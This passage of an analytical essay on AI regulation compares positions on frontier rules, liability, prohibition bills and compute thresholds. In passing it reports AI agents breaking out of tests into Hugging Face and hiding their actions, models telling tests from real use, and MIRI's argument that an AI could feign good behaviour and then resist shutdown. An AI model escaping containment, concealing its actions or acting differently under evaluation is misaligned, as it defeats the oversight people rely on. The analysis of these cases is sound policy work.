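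The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress and that control is enough without alignment. The objection about speed is most convincing for AI research itself. A developer that uses AI to improve AI needs no customers, and its engineers can adopt each new model in days. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this objection, arguing that AI development already relied heavily on AI and that further automation would probably be gradual. They may be right, but electric motors did not design better electric motors, so the history of electricity cannot settle the question.

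The journalist Derek Thompson agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how quickly society can strengthen its defences. They said it had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

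That clarification means slow adoption gives no extra time to prepare for misuse by criminals. The two researchers also clarified that they object most to measures that restrict people before there is clear evidence of harm, burden toolmakers for what others do with their tools, or bypass the normal legislative process. They see voluntary testing before release as only a mild case of such measures, and it could give defenders time to prepare.

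### What the July attack did to the argument

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was using them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

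These admissions weaken the argument that risks will emerge slowly because adoption is slow. The pace of development now matters directly, and a government cannot wait to see how customers use the product.

The authors say that much of their view has held up, including their expectation that warning signs would appear gradually. They argue that the misbehaving agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, yet the public still reacted fiercely. This is a fair point about the Hugging Face attack. It applies less well to Anthropic's three break-ins, which the company found only by deliberately searching 141,006 test runs, according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*.

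Kate Klonick, a law professor, argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype about the attack was pushing regulators toward the wrong fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with such critics. They write that known control methods would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI did not use them. Although theirs is the best-known argument for patience, they now want new rules for developers, but still not limits on what models can do. They want policymakers to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how the companies run themselves as an important way to slow reckless development.

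The two researchers also say that very rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work, before regulators had time to step in, would undermine their case for gradual adjustment. They call the industry's response to the incidents a test of their framework, so it would also count against them if companies didn't change their behaviour. In the 2025 essay they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction may already be failing, since AI has beaten some of the best human forecasters, according to a Hindustan Times headline. But the prediction allows the humans to work in teams with simple software, and such teams are harder to beat than individuals.

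They think one product, whether disappointing or impressive, should not settle the matter. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. They called this reaction strange, because a single release is such weak evidence of where a technology is going.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Many people who oppose rules for models think the law should concentrate on harmful things people do with them. Someone who clones a voice to empty another person's bank account commits fraud, whatever software is involved. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the motor's maker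 cannot make it safe for every purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it took no account of whether people would use a model in high-risk settings.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has said that existing rules hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools, as White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. At least three areas of law could apply. Fraud law covers people who use AI to deceive others. Negligence law lets victims recover money if they show that a company's failure to take reasonable care caused their loss. Product liability can make the manufacturer of a defective product pay even if it was careful, though American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product.

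This approach avoids having to define AI, and it punishes actual harm rather than predicted harm. Narayanan and Kapoor broadly favour it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. But they point out that it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI and that the cause of a harm can be hard to prove.

The July attack exposed one of the gaps. The main American computer crime statute punishes people who break into systems intentionally, and it is hard to say who intended the attack on Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, spoke at the same conference as Sacks and said it is "too easy" to blame the agent and hold nobody responsible. He warned that everyone's agents would end up attacking everyone else's. A negligence claim might succeed, but a law that covered only customers' uses would not have applied to the attack.

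Liability also works badly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The average yearly harm to society is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its average yearly loss is $0.5 billion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the chance of disaster would save society an average of $2.5 billion a year, but save the company only $0.25 billion. The company would be better off without the safeguard, even if the courts worked perfectly.

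Supporters of regulating uses should therefore accept some rules for models where the damage comes before any use, or where nobody could pay for it afterwards. Most cases of fraud, bad medical advice and biased hiring meet neither condition, so the case for relying on existing law is much stronger for them.

### Frozen definitions and protected incumbents

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that sorted systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, running on a model that had no single purpose, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models before they passed the law in 2024. They were lucky that the law was still a draft. If they had finished it two years earlier, companies would have been designing products around categories that did not fit.

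Narayanan and Kapoor give several examples of how this can go wrong. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", whether an insurer uses it to decide claims or only to read scanned text. It might make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for dangers that depend entirely on how customers use the model. Or it might treat every system that acts without step-by-step human approval as fully automated, which would discourage companies from inventing better forms of supervision.

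Early rules can also protect companies that are already large. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10%. Licensing can do more damage, because it lets the state decide who may compete. Large companies may therefore ask for rules they can easily afford.

Both objections are about how governments write rules, so better drafting can answer much of them. California's frontier AI law applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. A legislature can give its definitions an expiry date or let a regulator revise them. Delay may not help small companies either, since the largest developers will set the industry's practices if nobody else does.

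Narayanan and Kapoor say that their examples are arguments for flexibility, not against regulation. Rules sometimes speed up adoption. Registrations and commercial uses of small drones grew rapidly after the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote clear rules for them in 2016. A licensing scheme for all developers would not satisfy someone whose only objection is frozen definitions, or someone worried about incumbents. The first should support a rule that is easy to revise, and the second should support one that exempts small firms.

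### Delay and foreign rivals

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win cases they didn't deserve to win, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, computer owners would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own machines. He therefore considers it most dangerous for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. On the same day, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that can run on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026).

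Zuckerberg opposes any fixed timetable for government review before release. He argues that AI companies copy one another's advances within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put that lead at risk. He proposes that developers give the government training checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and lend it engineers. Officials could then use the unfinished model to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the final version was released to the public. Meta's board would approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them.

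*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's position with those of four other developers. It concludes that Meta rejects the premise of pre-release review and finds no mention of external audits in Meta's essay. The essay came out seven weeks before the White House accord that covers such audits.

The proposal has merit for cybersecurity, since officials would see a model earlier than they would under a review at release. But later training can add abilities that a checkpoint lacks, and officials who found something alarming would have no power to delay the release. The balance of power also works less well in biology, where attackers have the advantages that Chan and colleagues describe. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster, which would help but take years.

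His argument about rivals also fits awkwardly with his support for openness. Anyone in China can download an open-weight model on the day of its release. He also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which helps followers catch up. If a month's lead is as valuable as he says, these policies give away some of that advantage. He does support export controls on chips, which help protect the lead.

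Zuckerberg names several things that would make him adjust his position. One is harmful examples appearing in biology, although the first such example could itself be the disaster that a rule was supposed to prevent. Another is the American lead growing beyond a few months, in which case he accepts that taking more time over new risks might be safer. He also says that developers should coordinate if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour. These concessions make his position easier to test than the White House's, though Platformer, a technology newsletter, called his essay "facile" and "self-serving", and Meta has a commercial interest in quick releases.

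Trump has called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "high IQ" president, according to the Hindustan Times. He predicted that new rules would destroy American companies while China pulled ahead. Sacks also called the idea that AI will soon wipe out humanity a "hoax", but he was open to a federal law as long as it "actually makes sense". Neither has specified what evidence would justify a binding rule. The administration later negotiated the voluntary White House accord, so in practice it objects more to binding rules than to oversight.

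White reports that Vance told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and said that otherwise they should build defences against it. That advice assumes a company can stop while its rivals carry on, which the developers calling for common rules deny. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, sees the same problem between countries and called it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American restraint.

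If the American lead is as short as Zuckerberg believes, the fear of China is a good reason to avoid long delays to releases. It has little bearing on whether companies should report incidents, protect whistleblowers or pay for the damage their agents do, since none of these need delay a release. Some Republicans would go further than these measures. In September, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that could require government approval before companies launch certain models.

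## Two other answers: present harms first, and prohibition

Two other groups want action now but would consider the Cruz–Klobuchar bill the wrong kind of rule. One wants lawmakers to start with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. The other thinks governments should forbid anyone to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task) because no guideline can make it safe.

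### Harms that have already happened

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a still from a shop's security video. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in *Gender Shades* (2018) that three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Workers who help to build AI have also suffered. *Time* reported in 2023 that an OpenAI contractor in Kenya had paid people less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

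Gebru went on to co-lead a team on AI ethics at Google. With Emily Bender of the University of Washington and two others, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The title refers to language models, which the paper describes as stringing together likely words without understanding them. The four researchers argued that models absorbed prejudices from their training text because developers used more of it than anyone could check, and that readers would trust the models' output too much because it was fluent. Gebru lost her job in a dispute over the paper, though Google said she had resigned.

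The same four responded to the 2023 pause letter within days. They wanted immediate regulation too, but with different rules, which would require companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media, and stop them from exploiting workers. They objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds because they thought the harm comes from decisions that people and companies make. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face made much the same point about the July attack.

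The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, is stricter still. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which it wrote with two advocacy groups, proposes banning some uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, and requiring companies to prove that their other products are not harmful. This is close to the precautionary principle that Thierer opposes, applied to products already on sale.

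Just before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event a missed opportunity. They complained that it marginalised the people most affected by AI, such as workers fired by an algorithm and people profiled by lenders based on their postcode.

Legislators know more about present harms than about those that frontier rules address. They know what the harms are, who suffers them and often which product causes them, so they don't face Collingridge's problem of acting in ignorance. But less certain harms may still need rules. A law against biased hiring software, for example, would not have affected the July attack.

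Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. An opinion piece in The Wire Science argued that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies far less than dealing with the harm they already do. That was a good description of 2023, when company heads signed a one-sentence statement on extinction and carried on as before. It is less accurate now that OpenAI has paused training and Anthropic, according to Amodei, has delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. The piece also said there was no obvious path from current models to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. OpenAI's agents have since got around some of those efforts, though not all. The warnings may still flatter the companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world, but that doesn't make the warnings false.

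In a more recent version of the argument, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that a law for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would do little about surveillance or market power. They point out that AI depends on data brokers, cloud computing and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. Congress has preferred narrow fixes. The Privacy Act of 1974 covered only federal agencies, and a 1988 law protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

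### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Many in the present-harms camp believe that stories about extinction draw attention away from everything else. The best test of this so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

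The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They were still much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

The sample was large enough that the researchers would probably have noticed even a fairly small average drop in concern. But they measured the immediate effect of a few headlines, and years of news coverage might work differently. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a committee with time for ten hearings a year must drop one subject to add another. Critics mostly complain about the attention of legislators, journalists and funders, which the experiments did not test. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far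 when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Legislatures can sometimes address both present harms and frontier risks. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law and, two weeks later, a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts. But California is only one state, and it has a large legislative staff. A federal safety law could hinder efforts to address present harms more directly, by preempting state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, could have deprived people of new state protections, however much attention their concerns received.

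For campaigners trying to prevent human extinction from AI, present harms may be more a necessary part of their case than a competing cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaign and policy organisations, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in the answer.

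### The argument for prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent years trying to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. It now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Their argument starts with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system does well on its training tasks, rather than writing goals into it. Nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the system will pursue in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners with almost no calories. An AI could similarly behave as its makers want during training and pursue something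 else once it has more options. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would have reason to take resources people need and to resist being switched off, and that people would be unable to stop it.

Supporters of prohibition argue that testing does not remove the danger, because developers can learn only from failures they survive. They can study a weak system that misbehaves and then fix it. But the first system strong enough to defeat them might behave well until it did so, and they would have no second attempt.

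The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce aims nobody intended, but not how likely or how harmful those aims would be. Unlike evolution, developers can also inspect a model and retrain it many times. The choice between a ban and a strict rule depends largely on whether researchers can learn to control strong systems by studying weaker ones. Amodei thinks they can. The July attack does not settle this question, since OpenAI failed to contain its agents but did stop them and investigate.

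MIRI wants an international ban because, in its view, a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Its researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations). The coalition would also track AI chips and restrict research that could make smaller training runs more dangerous.

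The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less absolute. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

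People who think superintelligence can never be safe and people who expect researchers to succeed could therefore both sign the statement. But it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. If agreement from 60% of surveyed AI researchers were enough, governments might lift the prohibition while many experts still expected disaster. If 95% had to agree, a small minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades.

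### The Sanders–Casar bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans. The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced it in late September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

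The table gives its main categories. The definition of superintelligence comes from the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The warning signs come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and the computing threshold comes from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

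| Category | Definition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity | Permanent ban |
| AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | AI that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions | Ban |
| Advanced AI | AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, a number the government could adjust each year | Pause, then government approval |

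During the pause, companies could not train or modify advanced systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deployment.

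The department could inspect models and order companies to disconnect them from the internet, change them or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It could also take away a company's authorisation. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. These penalties are severe enough to change the incentives in the race between developers, as long as a court can tell when someone has broken the law.

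Superintelligence is difficult to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably met that definition. Three weeks later, the sponsors had changed it to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. But an AI might beat an average adult at 80 out of 100 mental tasks and the best expert at only 15, which would make it illegal by the first comparison and legal by the second. A regulator would also have to choose the 100 tasks.

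The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for it by letting a model try. The listed warning signs are easier to test for but may cover too much. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done in July, so a ban on AI that can deceive humans might already apply to them.

Computing power is much easier to measure. A developer with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, and an inspector could check the number of chips and how long they ran. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk. But the threshold measures the computing used in training, not the danger of the resulting model. If better software halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match a 10^25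 model two years later with a quarter of the operations. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would then cover more companies.

In practice, the threshold and the department's approvals would probably matter more than the ban. After the pause, officials would decide case by case which advanced models were safe enough, much as they would under strict frontier rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think such case-by-case approval cannot work, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model could pose. Common Dreams reported their objection as a criticism of a proposal by Amodei, but it applies equally to the approvals that would follow the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

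A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, when Democrats take over, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, but Trump could still veto it.

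### Amodei's reply

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's point about authoritarian states is strong against a pause in the United States alone. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them. His point is weaker against the kind of agreement MIRI wants. Amodei himself hopes for international limits on the speed of progress, and inspectors would probably find it easier to spot a huge training run than to measure how fast several companies' models were improving. But countries would give up more under a complete halt, so they would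 have more reason to cheat. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", is also unlikely to negotiate a halt.

How much a ban would limit AI's benefits depends on what it covers. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs and does not want to pause all AI. Many useful medical systems need far less than 10^25 operations to train, but a long pause would delay any cures that depend on more powerful models.

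Amodei and MIRI disagree most about safety. Amodei promised to stop if he changed his mind, but that leaves the decision with a company that has a great deal to lose by stopping. Casar replied to him on social media, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

### Rules that all three groups could accept

Supporters of frontier rules, critics of present harms and advocates of a ban could agree on several laws without settling their dispute over superintelligence. All three could support mandatory incident reporting if "incident" covered a wrongful arrest as well as an AI system's escape from a test. Whistleblower protection would help both an engineer who saw a dangerous experiment and a contractor whose employer mistreated staff. Making companies pay for harm their systems cause would make reckless development more expensive. It would also suit Gebru and her co-authors, who want to hold the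 people who build and deploy AI systems responsible.

Independent testing could also serve everyone if it covered discrimination as well as weapons and loss of control. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme. According to Congress Docket, the bill mentions civil liberties and labour markets alongside national security. Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further and make one expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection.

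The groups have already found some common political ground. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders has also proposed a halt to building data centres until Congress passes a law that protects workers, privacy and civil rights, as well as the future of humanity, from AI. Opposition to data centres has put him on the same side as Bannon, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.

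Critics who focus on present harms would still oppose a frontier law that displaced state rules on discrimination or surveillance. Advocates of a ban would oppose tests that gave companies official approval to keep building more powerful models. A law that required reporting and testing, left states free to go further and certified no model as safe would avoid both objections.

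## What acting early gains and what it costs

Both sides of the timing debate accept that a safety rule can come too early or too late. A simple model with invented numbers helps show where they disagree. Suppose a rule costs 10 units whenever legislators write it, and a particular danger has a 20% chance of being real. A real danger does 200 units of harm if it strikes before a rule is in force, and none after that. Legislators who wait find out whether the danger is real and write the rule only if they need it. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes before this late rule is in force.

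Acting now costs 10. The average cost of waiting is:

0.2 × (200q + 10(1 − q))

If *q* is 0.1, waiting costs 5.8 and is the better choice. If *q* is 0.5, waiting costs 21, about twice as much as acting now. The two choices cost the same when *q* is about 0.21.

Two people can therefore agree on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and what the rule costs, and still disagree about when to write it. Much of the dispute about AI is of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect warning signs to appear gradually, which makes *q* low, while Amodei fears that badly behaved agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, which makes *q* high.

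The speed of legislation also matters. Suppose a law takes effect 18 months after convincing evidence of a danger appears, which is as long as Illinois is leaving between signing its audit law and the first audits. If the danger is equally likely to strike at any time in the ten years after the evidence appears, *q* is 0.15 and waiting is better. If that period is five years, *q* is 0.3 and acting now is better.

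Some people disagree about the other numbers. If the danger has only a 5% chance of being real, waiting is always at least as good as acting now, whatever *q* is. If the chance is 20% but the harm is 2,000, acting now is better once *q* passes 0.02. So people who fear extinction can support early rules even if they think there will probably be time to react.

The model also makes early rules look better than they should, because it assumes that they work perfectly and that rules that turn out to be unnecessary impose no continuing burden. The figures in the table don't rely on these assumptions.

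| What happens to the early rule | Cost of acting now | Acting now is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents all the harm and costs 10 once | 10 | 0.21 |
| It prevents all the harm, but if the danger is not real, nobody repeals it and it costs another 10 | 18 | 0.42 |
| It prevents half the harm until evidence appears, when officials improve it at no extra cost | 10 + 20q | 0.44 |
| It prevents half the harm and nobody can improve it | 30 | 0.74 |

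An imperfect early rule is much easier to justify if officials can revise it, which supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

### The evidence dilemma

The model's most doubtful assumption is that people who wait will learn whether the danger is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks appears slowly. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend a policy.

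Researchers have good evidence about some risks, such as scams, but rely more on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory for others, including loss of control. Time alone may not fill this gap, because pre-release tests poorly predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. A regulator in 2028 may therefore have less reason to trust test results than one today, even with more of them available.

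Companies know much more about their models than they publish, including what they trained them on and what went wrong during development. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if recent growth continues.

### Rules that produce evidence

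In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to address it. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines.

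Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can make that evidence harder to get. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid putting risks in writing, since an engineer's email about a dangerous design can help the other side in a lawsuit. A law that requires every developer to document its risks removes the advantage of having no record.

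The three researchers compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its authors had company ties. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. Bommasani's group did not oppose all rules, and in 2025 he and a slightly larger group recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

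Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner because they can produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that would do so, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, security documentation and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, China three and the United States one.

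They expect some companies to do unnecessary paperwork under such rules, and consider that burden practically negligible. This is reasonable for registration, but an independent assessment that a company must finish before release can delay a product as much as a substantive rule would. If a disclosure law requires companies to report only the dangers they know about, it gives them a reason not to look for any. A useful law would also require them to test for dangers.

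### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Even a process rule must specify which models it covers. Legislators have mostly relied on the number of operations used in training, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and developers can estimate the number before training starts. Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 combined the same threshold with a computing cost of more than $100 million.

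Those two tests covered roughly the same models at first. On chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the price of computing fell by three-quarters, the same run would cost $35 million and fall outside the bill. The bill would have let a new state body change the operations threshold starting in 2027.

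Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but later bills kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York replaced a cost test with California's revenue test. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, largely followed the states' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same number of operations and varies its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, does not count operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

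| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | None |
| RAISE Act, original version | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Over $5 million spent on one frontier model and $100 million in total |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
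| RAISE Act, amended in 2026 | Follows SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Duties vary with size |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026 bill) | Over $100 million in computing | At least $500 million earned from the system |

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper, so an office set up to supervise a handful of models could soon have dozens. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above the lower European threshold of 10^25 operations, though researchers estimated that a few others had passed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

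A threshold based on training compute can also miss capable models. Developers increasingly improve results by giving a model more computing power when it answers a question, which lets it reason for longer or try several answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that does this. The EU's threshold and Biden's order both ignored computing after training. A developer could also stay under the threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one, and New York removed the clause that would have covered this. Regulators would struggle to catch a false report because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, existing regimes have no independent technical way to check the figures.

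Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules. They say that computing power may be the only workable test until governments can evaluate models well, and that a mistake means a little extra paperwork for some company. That answers the objection that thresholds cover too many models, but not the objection that they miss dangerous ones.

Legislators have adjusted to the first problem by attaching fewer requirements to the computing threshold alone. In California, a developer that exceeds the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has to publish only a high-level transparency report, according to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year because, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, the law could otherwise cover more and more developers.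 But the department can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. The computing threshold was a usable first guess for deciding who should file reports, but it would be a much worse basis for deciding which models are safe.

### If-then commitments and expiry dates

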